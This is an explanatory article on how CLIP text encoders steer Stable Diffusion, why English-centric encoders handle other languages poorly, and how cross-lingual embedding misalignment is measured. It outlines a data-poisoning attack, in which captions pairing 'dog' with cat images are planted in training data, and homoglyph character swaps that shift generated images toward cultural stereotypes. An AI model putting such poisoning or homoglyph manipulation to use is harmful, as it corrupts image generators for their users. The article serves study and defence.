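# Misaligned text embeddings and multilingual security gaps in diffusion models

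## How a text encoder steers a diffusion model

A text-to-image diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, and a text prompt guides each step. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), Kakebayashi and Mori claimed that the image generator can receive different signals for the same request in English and Japanese, and that this makes some languages easier to attack than others. They studied data poisoning, in which someone plants images with the wrong captions in a model's training data and the model learns the wrong associations from them.

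The two researchers, from Waseda University in Tokyo, trace the problem to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into the vectors that guide image generation. They worked with Stable Diffusion v2 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), two openly released models from Stability AI. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind both. That design also has a U-Net, the network that removes noise, and an autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them.

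### From a prompt to token vectors

A tokenizer first splits a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The tokenizer in these models gives each of these five words one token, while a rarer word may need several. It also adds a marker at the start and another at the end, and pads the list to 77 positions. The numbers don't yet reflect meaning, so the number for "dog" is no closer to the number for "puppy" than to the one for "invoice".

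A diffusion model gets the prompt's meaning from its text encoder. The encoder looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers, in which each position takes in information from other positions. An embedding is any vector that represents a word, a prompt or an image inside a model, and the encoder outputs a list of them, one per token position. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) report in *SDXL* that each of these token vectors has 1,024 entries in Stable Diffusion v2 and 2,048 in SDXL.

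Both models take their text encoders from the CLIP family. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs a text encoder with an image encoder. According to OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, the text encoder uses masked self-attention, which means that each position takes in information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "photo" therefore holds nothing about a dog, while the vectors at "dog" and at the end marker can reflect the whole phrase. This is why word order matters. In Kakebayashi and Mori's Japanese prompts, the word for the animal comes first, so every later vector can carry some trace of it.

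CLIP can also condense a prompt into one summary vector, which it computes from its output at the end marker. This vector is convenient for comparing prompts, but the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v2 receives the full sequence of token vectors instead. Two prompts with similar summary vectors may still give the U-Net different sequences, for instance because the concept appears at another position or is split into several fragments. SDXL uses both the sequence and a summary vector (the "pooled" embedding) from one of its two encoders. Comparing summary vectors therefore provides only indirect evidence of what the image generator receives.

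### Cross-attention and denoising

Stable Diffusion does not remove noise from pixels. Its autoencoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers per position, so a 512 × 512 image with three colour values per pixel becomes a 64 × 64 grid with 16,384 numbers in all, a 48th of the original. The name for this compressed image is a latent. During training the developers add a known amount of noise to the latent of a real picture, and the U-Net has to predict that noise. Rombach and colleagues write the quantity that training makes small as

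$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y)\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise added to the latent, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the step, which tells the U-Net how noisy the latent is, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta(y)$ its token vectors, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the U-Net's prediction. The caption serves only as a hint for this prediction. The token vectors for "dog" help the U-Net guess what lies under the noise if they usually came with pictures of dogs during training. The link between word and picture forms only in this way.

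To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. The U-Net estimates the noise, the sampler removes some of it, and the cycle repeats, often for about 50 steps. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the denoised latent into pixels.

The prompt acts on this process through the cross-attention layers of the U-Net. Each of them computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

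The matrix $Q$ (the queries) has one row for each position in the image, and the layer computes it by multiplying the U-Net's intermediate representation of the image by a weight matrix learned in training. The matrices $K$ (the keys) and $V$ (the values) have one row for each token, and the layer computes them from the token vectors in the same way, each with its own weight matrix. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of image position and token. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key row, keeps them from growing with $d$. The softmax function turns each image position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by $V$ gives each position a weighted average of the tokens' value rows.

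Suppose a snout is forming in one corner of the image. The query there might match the key for "dog" well, giving that token 0.7 of the attention weight and the other tokens the remaining 0.3. That corner then receives mostly the value row for "dog". The same calculation happens at many positions at once. According to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023), Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers on grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions a side, and the finest grid has 4,096 positions. A single token's weights across the grid form a map of where that token acts. *Separate-and-Enhance* (2023) uses such maps to train models to mix up the objects in a prompt less often.

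In the formula, a token vector's effect depends only on its numbers and how the learned weight matrices transform them, not on whether the vector means "dog". Those matrices were learned from the vectors of the training captions. In the text-to-image model of Rombach and colleagues, the text encoder and the U-Net were trained together, so each could adapt to the other. Stable Diffusion v2 instead uses what Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* calls a "fixed, pretrained text encoder", so its U-Net had to adapt to the vectors that encoder produced.

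### Classifier-free guidance

Image generators usually exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replace the condition (here, the caption) with an empty one at random, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation the network makes both predictions, and the sampler combines them. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the form common in text-to-image work, which in the notation used above is

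$$\hat{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,y)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the empty prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, a scale of 0 ignores the prompt, 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and anything higher also pushes away from what the model would draw unprompted. The gain can be large. On a standard set of captioned photographs, Rombach and colleagues nearly halved their model's FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, from 23.31 to 12.63 with a scale of 1.5. But the scale multiplies the whole difference between the two predictions, whether or not that difference stands for what the user meant. If a prompt in some language moves the U-Net towards the wrong content, guidance moves it further that way, and if the prompt barely registers,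 there is little to multiply.

### What CLIP learns from captions

CLIP's training data are images with the captions that accompanied them, mostly from the web. Training proceeds in batches. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the image encoder produces $N$ image vectors $u_1,\dots,u_N$ and the text encoder $N$ summary vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, all scaled to length 1. The dot product $u_i\cdot v_j$ then measures how similar image $i$ and caption $j$ are. For each image the loss is

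$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/T)}$$

with a mirror-image term for each caption. The temperature $T$ sets how sharply the loss separates the right caption from the rest. To make the loss small, the encoders must give each image a vector close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch.

The word "dog" gets a useful embedding because it appeared in many captions paired with pictures of dogs, while captions about cats and aeroplanes served as wrong answers. Training uses no dictionary or translated text, so if *anjing*, the Indonesian word for dog, never occurs in the captions, no term of the loss pulls it towards pictures of dogs or towards the English word. The encoder will still produce vectors for it, because the tokenizer can break any string into known fragments, but those vectors reflect what the encoder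 learned about the fragments from other captions. A few Indonesian captions in a mainly English collection would teach the encoder something, though much less than it learned about "dog".

The loss also applies only to the summary vectors. Training never compares the other token vectors with an image and shapes them only through their contribution to the summary. In both Stable Diffusion v2 and SDXL, the U-Net gets token vectors from the second-to-last layer of the text encoder, while the summary vector comes from the last layer.

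### The encoders of the main models

Stable Diffusion v2 uses the text encoder of OpenCLIP ViT-H, an open reproduction of CLIP. According to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-H/14*, the model was trained on the English subset of LAION-5B, a collection of image and caption pairs from the web published by the non-profit LAION. Schuhmann (2022) puts that subset at 2.3 billion pairs, compared with 400 million in the private dataset used for OpenAI's original CLIP. Stability AI also trained the U-Net mainly on English captions from LAION-5B, and warns that the model's ability with non-English prompts is "significantly worse". Since the text encoder and the U-Net, which cross-attention layers connect, were both trained mainly on English, a weak result in Turkish does not by itself show which one caused it.

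SDXL combines two text encoders, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L and the larger OpenCLIP ViT-bigG. At each token position, it concatenates 768 numbers from the first with 1,280 from the second. OpenAI states that its model was not "purposefully trained in or evaluated on any languages other than English", but the training data may still include some captions in other languages. The public release of ViT-bigG has "LAION2B" in its name, which suggests that it was trained on the same English data as ViT-H. Podell and colleagues describe the U-Net's training data only as an "internal dataset", so the languages of its captions are unknown.

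There is less evidence on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026), a study of image generation in 14 languages, lists two CLIP encoders and T5 XXL, a language model trained only on text, for Stable Diffusion 3. Version 3.5 appears to keep all three. The study lists the same set for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev, but the larger CLIP encoder in that entry is probably a mistake, since FLUX.1 normally loads only the smaller one and T5. Both models also replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes text and image together, so the cross-attention formula does not describe them exactly. *MuLan* (Xing, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) classes both T5 and CLIP as English-centric encoders, meaning they were trained mostly on English text. By that classification, adding T5 does not make these models multilingual. Many generators from 2025 and 2026 instead use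 multilingual language models as their encoders.

### Data poisoning and the attack success rate

Data poisoning exploits how the U-Net links words to pictures. For example, some training pairs might combine the caption "a photo of a dog" with a picture of a cat. On those pairs, the U-Net lowers its loss by predicting a cat under the noise when it receives the token vectors for "dog". With enough of these pairs, the prompt "a photo of a dog" begins to produce cats. The concept in the poisoned text (the dog) is the target class, and the concept in the poisoned image (the cat) is the destination class.

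The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{images for the target class that show the destination class}}{\text{all images generated for the target class}}$$

If a model draws 1,000 images for prompts about dogs and 300 of them show cats, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30%. Kakebayashi and Mori generated 1,000 images for each condition and sorted them with a CLIP classifier, which compares an image's embedding with those of the candidate labels and picks the closest. The classifier's labels agreed with human inspection in 91.2% of cases.

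Dog and cat were one of four such pairs in their experiment. They wrote every poisoned caption in English, fine-tuned the U-Net on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and then tested it with prompts in ten languages. Each test used the same altered U-Net for all ten languages, so a Japanese prompt about a dog could differ from an English one only in the vectors the text encoder produced.

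## What an English-trained encoder does with other languages

A CLIP text encoder does not check which language a prompt is in. It processes a Hebrew or Turkish prompt the same way as an English one and gives no error message. The user gets an image whether or not it is related to the prompt.

### From foreign words to fragments

CLIP's tokenizer works with bytes, the units in which computers store text. To build its vocabulary, OpenAI started with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merged the most frequent pairs of neighbouring units in mostly English text, until the list had about 49,000 entries. Common English words therefore became single tokens. The tokenizer can still encode any other string, at worst with one token per byte.

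The tokenizer splits text into smaller pieces in some languages than in others. The Indonesian *anjing* (dog) has only plain Latin letters, so a few fragments that also occur in English captions will cover it. A Cyrillic or Hebrew letter takes two bytes and a Japanese character usually three, so 犬, also "dog", may need three tokens that mean nothing separately. A Japanese sentence of 30 characters may need up to 90 tokens, and the usual software cuts off whatever exceeds the 77 positions. *CLIPPO* (2022) presents a model that avoids this problem by reading text as an image. For most languages, its input sequences were shorter than those from the conventional tokenizers in the comparison.

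If a fragment rarely occurs in the training captions, its starting vector may stay close to its random initial values. If the fragment is common, its vector reflects other words instead. For example, if the tokenizer splits *anjing* into *an* and *jing*, the encoder starts from an English article and a syllable it has mostly met in Chinese names.

An encoder can still learn a word that its tokenizer splits into odd pieces, but it needs training captions in that word's language. *LiT* (2021), which studied text encoders trained to match a fixed image encoder, found that models with an English-only vocabulary could still learn decent representations of other languages because their tokenizers also fell back to bytes.

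### Stray captions and shared words

An English-centric encoder is still trained on some text in other languages. A three-word caption gives automatic filters little evidence of its language, and an English caption may include a Greek place name or a Korean singer's name in Korean letters. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, describe the training text as primarily English with occasional foreign characters or words. An encoder learns other languages unevenly from this text. Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, found that Stable Diffusion 2 could draw snow from the Japanese word, although it did badly on Japanese nouns overall.

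Languages with the Latin alphabet have another advantage. They often use the English word for specialised items, as *LiT* points out, and many of their other words look much like English ones. For example, Saxon and Wang found that Stable Diffusion 2 could draw a guitar from the Indonesian word *gitar*. The Indonesian word for dog, *anjing*, does not resemble the English word.

### How performance declines across languages

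*Parameter-Efficient Cross-lingual Transfer of Vision and Language Models via Translation-based Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2023) tests how well the original English CLIP matches photographs with captions in 11 languages, using the same 1,000 images for each language. The score is the share of queries for which CLIP ranks the right match first, and guessing would give about 0.1%. The paper then repeats the test with the captions translated into English by Google Translate.

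That test compares CLIP's summary vectors, which the U-Net in Stable Diffusion v2 does not receive. Saxon and Wang compared generated images instead. They put 193 nouns for tangible things, in seven languages, into translations of "a photograph of ___" and generated ten images per noun in each language. Their correctness score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of these images and those of the images from the English prompt, multiplied by 100 in the table.

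| Language | Script | CLIP matching, original captions (%) | CLIP matching, captions translated into English (%) | Stable Diffusion 2, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 62.1 | 62.1 | 76 |
| French | Latin | 32.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Spanish | Latin | 31.3 | 59.7 | 54 |
| German | Latin | 25.3 | 60.6 | 51 |
| Italian | Latin | 25.0 | 58.8 | – |
| Japanese | Japanese | 6.8 | 50.7 | 31 |
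| Polish | Latin | 5.7 | 60.1 | – |
| Turkish | Latin | 4.5 | 60.1 | – |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.7 | 53.7 | – |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.4 | 56.7 | 34 |
| Korean | Korean | 0.6 | 58.0 | – |
| Indonesian | Latin | – | – | 37 |
| Hebrew | Hebrew | – | – | 29 |

The Korean score rises from 0.6% to 58.0% when the language of the captions changes but the photographs and both encoders stay the same, so CLIP's difficulty must be with the Korean text. The size of the decline varies by language. French keeps about half of the English score and Polish less than a tenth, while even the original Korean score is several times chance.

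The languages fall in a similar order when judged by the generated images. In a smaller test with more complicated prompts, Saxon and Wang treated a correctness score below 50, combined with low similarity between the images and the English word, as a sign that a model lacked a concept. The average correctness scores for Spanish and German are just above 50, and Indonesian's is much closer to Chinese's than to German's. Xing and colleagues likewise report that diffusion models with CLIP encoders generalise somewhat to Romance languages such as French but do much worse in others, especially East Asian languages.

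### The WALIP test

An older experiment seems to show a sudden break between languages. *Utilizing Language-Image Pretraining for Efficient and Robust Bilingual Word Alignment* (Dinh, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) introduced WALIP, a method for translating single words without a dictionary. WALIP first computes the CLIP similarity between each word and 3,000 photographs, then pairs words that score highly on the same photographs, such as "tiger shark" and the French *requin*. It also has a separate set of word vectors for each language, learned from Wikipedia text alone. It looks for a linear map that carries the vectors of the paired words in one language onto those of their partners in the other. It then applies the map to the whole vocabulary, takes the best matches as new pairs, and repeats.

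WALIP's top-ranked translation of English words was correct 92.6% of the time for French, 92.2% for Spanish, 92.6% for German, 90.7% for Italian and 82.7% for Russian when it used a suitable CLIP model for each language. Dinh and colleagues then used the English CLIP for every language. The initial word pairs became less accurate for all five languages, but the final scores stayed mostly the same for French, Spanish, German and Italian. The score for Russian fell to nearly 0. They concluded that an English CLIP can serve languages similar to English.

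These final scores overstate how well the encoder handles French, because the second stage does not use CLIP. When the researchers chose the initial pairs by shared spelling alone, WALIP still reached 92.0% for French and 92.1% for German, but 0.0% for Russian. A rough set of initial pairs is evidently enough for languages that share many words with English.

The Russian collapse is just as hard to interpret. In a separate test on Russian, Dinh and colleagues varied the photographs and found that initial pairs that were 9.1% accurate led to a final score of 4.4%, while pairs that were 10.3% accurate led to 82.1%, so a small difference at the start can decide the outcome. The English CLIP fell below the accuracy the second stage needs for Russian, but the final score does not show by how much. The drop in initial accuracy for all five languages fits the gradual decline in the table better.

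### One foreign character

Struppek and colleagues tested a much smaller change to prompts, replacing characters with homoglyphs, which are characters from different scripts that look alike, such as the Latin "o" and the Greek omicron. A reader may not notice the swap, but the tokenizer receives different bytes. When they replaced the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a similar-looking Korean character, both DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.5 drew women with a Korean appearance. When they replaced the first letter of "A city in bright sunshine" with a Greek capital alpha, DALL-E 2 drew cities with Greek architecture.

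The test used 30 prompts about people, buildings and other cultural subjects such as food and dress, with a single character inserted where an adjective like "Greek" would go. Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated 100 images per prompt with the character and 100 without, from the same random seeds. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, was then used to check whether each image showed the expected culture. For images of people, the Korean character raised the share of "yes" answers from 0.8% to 67.7%. The letter ọ, found in several African languages and in Vietnamese, raised the share for African appearance from 12.3% to 99.1%. An omicron raised the share for Greek-style buildings from 6.9% to 54.5%. The Cyrillic character had little effect on images of people (0.5% to 1.3%) and somewhat more on buildings (0% to 10.5%).

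These numbers depend on what BLIP-2 has learned to label an "African appearance", so they measure resemblance to a stereotype. A second measure, the increase in CLIP similarity between the images and a prompt that names the culture, gave a consistent pattern. The effect also appears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which belongs to the same family as one of the models in the poisoning study. There the Korean character raised the share for images of people from 1.1% to 78.4%, while the Cyrillic one had no measurable effect. The effect weakens in longer prompts, and explicit details such as blond hair can interfere with it.

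#### How they traced the effect to the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues computed CLIP embeddings for single characters and plotted them in two dimensions. Characters from the same script formed clusters, so the encoder separates scripts. They then subtracted the embedding of the Latin "o" from the embedding of a foreign character and added the difference to the embedding of "A man sitting at a table". The resulting images reflected the culture associated with the foreign character, even though the prompt contained only Latin letters.

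They also tested whether the encoder links a script to words about its culture. Let $A$ be a set of Latin letters, $B$ a set of Greek letters, $X$ a set of words such as "American" and "Berlin", and $Y$ a set such as "Greece" and "Athens". For the embedding of each word $w$ they computed

$$s(w)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

which is positive when the word is closer to the Latin letters. The effect size is then

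$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

For the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.5, $d$ was 1.81 for Greek, 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the African letters, and all five values were statistically significant. For M-CLIP, an encoder trained on about a hundred languages, the values ranged from −0.46 to 0.40 and none was significant.

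The added difference vectors are the most direct evidence here, since they change only the U-Net's input. But the U-Net also contributes to the effect, because it must have learned to turn such vectors into Korean faces or Greek buildings. Struppek and colleagues attribute the result to the interaction between the text encoder and the U-Net.

#### The remedy

Their remedy changes the encoder and leaves the U-Net alone. They made two copies of the trained encoder, kept one fixed ($E$) and adjusted the other ($E'$) to minimise

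$$L=-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z)\big)-\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z\in B_h}\cos\big(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\big)$$

Here $B$ and $B_h$ are batches of English prompts, $H$ is the set of homoglyphs, and $z\oplus h$ is the prompt $z$ with one Latin letter replaced by the homoglyph $h$. The first term keeps the embeddings of ordinary prompts where they were. The second trains the new encoder to map a prompt with a homoglyph to the embedding of the original spelling.

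Training on five homoglyphs took 500 steps, or about 25 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards, the Korean character no longer changed the share of people with a Korean appearance (0.8% with and without it). The corresponding share for ọ fell from 99.1% to 13.9%, compared with 11.6% for Latin-only prompts. Image quality barely declined, with FID rising from 17.05 to 17.22, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, fell from 69.8% to 68.7%. Since the U-Net did not change, the results are also good evidence that the encoder causes these characters' effect on appearance.

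The method suits English prompts that contain disguised characters. It would do little for someone who writes in Korean, because the encoder learns to treat a Korean letter as an "o" without learning any Korean. Blocking all non-Latin characters would be worse for that user. Struppek and colleagues also suggest training encoders on multilingual data from the start.

### Script, training text and distance from English

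Three explanations for poor encoding are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same language. Korean, for example, has an unfamiliar script, a grammar and vocabulary very different from English, and probably few captions in the training data.

Script alone cannot explain the differences between languages. CLIP matches Polish and Turkish captions less well than Japanese ones, even though Polish and Turkish use the Latin alphabet. Indonesian also uses it, but its correctness score in Stable Diffusion 2 is only three points above that of Chinese. Indonesian and Turkish also do badly in the poisoning experiment by Kakebayashi and Mori. A shared script probably helps mainly because it lets words in different languages look alike. Saxon and Wang found that if a model could draw a concept from one Latin-script language, it could often draw it from another, which is what we would expect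 if the languages shared words.

Languages differ from English in both grammar and vocabulary, and vocabulary seems to matter more in these tests. Putting nouns into a fixed template caused grammatical errors in some languages, but Saxon and Wang found that such errors had a limited effect on the images. A prompt for a photograph of one animal also hardly tests grammar. French scores higher than German in the matching test, although German, like English, is a Germanic language. This may be because English borrowed many words from French, but differences in the training data could also explain it.

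The amount of training text is the most plausible underlying cause. With enough captions, an encoder can learn an unfamiliar script, as the byte-based models in *LiT* did, and words that look nothing like English. In the matching test of Zhang and colleagues, Turkish rises from 4.5% with the English CLIP to 59.3% with M-CLIP, so an encoder can learn Turkish despite its differences from English. However, M-CLIP also has a different tokenizer and a text encoder that had already learned from multilingual text, so the gain may not come only from more captions. The number of captions that got past the English filter also matters, and it may be small even for a language as common on the web as Russian. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Saxon and Wang varied the amount of text in one language while keeping everything else fixed, so their results do not show how much each cause contributes.

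### What survives when the meaning is lost

Poor encoding can produce pictures that are consistently wrong rather than random. Saxon and Wang found that DALL-E Mini and DALL-E Mega, two older models trained mainly on English, consistently drew people when given the Japanese word for "dog" and green landscapes when given the Japanese word for "airplane", so they still treated the two words differently. With Hebrew prompts, even this difference tended to disappear. Stable Diffusion 2 and two other models drew outdoor scenes that looked vaguely like Israel for "dog", "airplane" and "face" alike. Across the models they tested, images of different concepts resembled each other most when the prompts were in Hebrew.

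Saxon and Wang suspect that a small and unrepresentative sample of Hebrew captions is responsible. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 captions with Hebrew words, mostly under pictures taken in Israel, and only ten of them mention a dog. The encoder then has thousands of examples that connect Hebrew letters with Israeli scenery, but only ten that connect a particular Hebrew word with dogs. The script is also easy to detect, since every Hebrew letter begins with the same byte. The results of Struppek and colleagues fit this account, because a single character carries cultural associations even though it has no meaning of its own. Holtermann and colleagues later examined how far such surface cues override what a prompt means.

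## What misalignment is and how to measure it

A model prompted for a dog may confuse it with something else, or it may draw much the same scene whatever the word, as the Japanese and Hebrew examples showed. A single score for a language's distance from English would not distinguish these two failures.

Misalignment means that prompts with the same meaning in different languages get embeddings that the image generator does not treat alike. The definition involves the generator as well as the encoder, because two embeddings may differ in a direction that the U-Net's weight matrices ignore. The most direct test gives the U-Net the same noisy latent twice, once with a prompt $p$ in English and once with its translation into language $\ell$, and compares the two noise predictions:

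$$D_\ell(p)=\mathbb{E}_{z_t,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(p_\ell)\big)-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau_\theta(p_{\mathrm{en}})\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

A value of 0 would mean both prompts guide the image identically. Any rewording raises the value a little, so we need a baseline for comparison, such as the difference between "a photo of a dog" and "a picture of a dog". A large value shows that something is wrong, but we have to look at the embeddings to find out what.

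### The parts of an embedding

*On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020), which studied the multilingual text model mBERT, assumes that a sentence's embedding is the sum of a part that identifies the language and a part that carries the meaning. The same idea works for a list of concepts translated into several languages. Let $x_{\ell,c}$ be the embedding of concept $c$ in language $\ell$, and write

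$$x_{\ell,c}=m+a_\ell+b_c+r_{\ell,c}$$

Here $m$ is the mean embedding over all languages and concepts. The language offset $a_\ell$ is the mean for language $\ell$ minus $m$. The concept part $b_c$ is the English embedding of the concept minus the English mean, and $r_{\ell,c}$ is the remainder. English is the reference because the U-Net learned from mostly English captions, and this choice makes the remainder zero for English.

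A language has a pure offset if its remainders are zero and only $a_\ell$ differs from the English value, so its concepts keep their English arrangement but are all shifted by the same amount. Concept separation has shrunk if $r_{\ell,c}=-(1-k)\,b_c$ for some $k$ between 0 and 1, which makes every difference between concepts $k$ times its English size. Concepts are confused if $r_{\ell,c}=b_{c'}-b_c$, which puts concept $c$ where $c'$ belongs. Real languages can combine all three failures, to different degrees for different concepts.

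The estimated offset depends on the prompts. Very frequent words such as "of" dominate a language's mean, while differences in content tend to average out. With a fixed template, the offset also reflects the template's wording and its usual number of tokens. The prompts in each language must cover the same concepts, or a difference in topic will look like a difference in language.

### A toy example

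The vectors in this table are invented for illustration. Each language has only two concepts, and each embedding has only three entries.

| | English | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | (0.55, 0.45, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
| "cat" | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 3) | (0.45, 0.55, 3) | (1, 0, 3) |
| Kind of failure | – | pure offset | offset and shrunken separation | offset and confused concepts |
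| Cosine of "dog" with English "dog" | 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0 |
| The same after subtracting each language's mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Separation ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The separation ratio is the distance between "dog" and "cat" in a language divided by the same distance in English:

$$S_\ell=\frac{\|x_{\ell,\mathrm{dog}}-x_{\ell,\mathrm{cat}}\|}{\|x_{\mathrm{en},\mathrm{dog}}-x_{\mathrm{en},\mathrm{cat}}\|}$$

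The raw cosine is low for all three languages, which makes language A look badly encoded even though it distinguishes the two animals exactly as English does. The centred cosine, which subtracts each language's mean first, corrects this and detects the swap in language C, but it gives B a perfect score because cosine ignores length. The separation ratio detects the problem in B but not the swap in C, so a study needs both the centred cosine and the separation ratio.

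The offset also distorts comparisons within a language. The cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0 in English and 0.90 in language A, even though the distance between them is the same in both languages. High cosine similarity between different concepts therefore does not by itself show that they are closer together.

Subtracting the mean can diagnose an offset, but the U-Net does not subtract it. The attention formula partly explains how the offset affects the U-Net. If every token vector shifts by the same $a$, all the tokens' scores at a given image position change by the same amount, so the softmax weights stay the same. The values do change, and every image position receives the same extra vector $W_V a$, where $W_V$ is the weight matrix for the values. In real prompts the weights change too, because the vector at the start marker is the same in every language and does not shift. Even a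 simple shift can affect the image. When Struppek and colleagues added the difference between a foreign letter and a Latin one to a prompt's embedding, the cultural setting of the images changed.

The part that a language's embeddings share may also be more complicated than a shift. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on searching documents in several languages, compares mean subtraction with removing the dominant directions of a language's embeddings. Removing these directions can eliminate more of the language's influence, but it may also delete differences between concepts along those directions.

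### Measures for a whole vocabulary

Researchers usually summarise alignment across hundreds of concepts in one number. The four measures below are common, and each misses at least one of the failures in the toy example.

| Measure | Language A | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation retrieval among English words | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Translation retrieval among both languages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
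| Centred kernel alignment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error left after the best rotation | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on English | 100% | 100% | 0% |

#### Translation retrieval

Translation retrieval asks whether a word's nearest neighbour is its translation. If $u_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$ in the tested language, $v_i$ its English counterpart and $s$ a similarity such as cosine, the score over $N$ concepts is

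$$R_{\mathrm{weak}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[s(u_i,v_i)>\max_{j\neq i}s(u_i,v_j)\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024) calls a model that passes this test weakly aligned. Strong alignment also requires the translation to be closer than any other word in the query's own language. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) illustrates the difference with the English "fast" and the French *rapide*. Under weak alignment, *rapide* only has to be closer to "fast" than to "slow" or "cucumber", even if *lent* (slow) and *concombre* (cucumber) are closer still.

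Weak retrieval helps find confused concepts, since its wrong matches show which words the encoder mixes up. It cannot detect a pure offset like language A's, and *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) warns that it can give a high score even when two languages lie far apart. In that paper's experiments, strong alignment better predicted how well text models carried a skill from one language to another. But all three toy languages fail strong retrieval, so it cannot distinguish between them.

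Language B narrowly passes the weak test, since its "dog" has a cosine of 0.178 with English "dog" and 0.146 with English "cat". *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) defines strong alignment as requiring a word's cosine with its translation to exceed its cosine with unrelated words by at least $\delta$ in all but a small share of cases. With $\delta=0.1$, language A would pass and B would fail.

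The direction of the search also affects the score. *uCLIP* (Chung, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested image and caption matching in five languages with little training data. On Finnish captions for one set of photographs, M-CLIP put the right caption in its top ten for only 34.7% of images, but the right image in its top ten for 63.0% of captions. The paper's own model scored 56.9% and 56.1%, so it was better than M-CLIP at finding captions but worse at finding images.

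#### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the pattern of similarities among concepts in two languages. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the English and foreign embeddings, with one row per concept in the same order, after subtracting each language's mean. In its linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means that the concepts have the same arrangement in both languages. CKA also works when the vectors have different lengths, so it can compare the encoders of Stable Diffusion v2 and SDXL.

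CKA is designed to be unaffected by offsets, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale. All three toy languages score 1, as would any two-concept example. With more concepts, swapping "dog" and "cat" would lower the score, but only slightly if the two words relate to "aeroplane" and "guitar" in similar ways.

#### The error left after the best rotation

This measure finds the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the foreign embeddings as close as possible to the English ones, and reports the mismatch that remains:

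$$E=\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\frac{\|X-YR\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

A low error suggests that a simple linear map could repair the encoder. WALIP relied on a similar assumption when it translated words with a map between two sets of word vectors. The measure detects the shrinkage in language B, with an error of 0.81, unless the analyst first rescales both languages' embeddings to the same size. It misses the swap in C because a 180-degree rotation puts both animals back in place. The U-Net cannot apply that rotation, so it would draw a cat for "dog".

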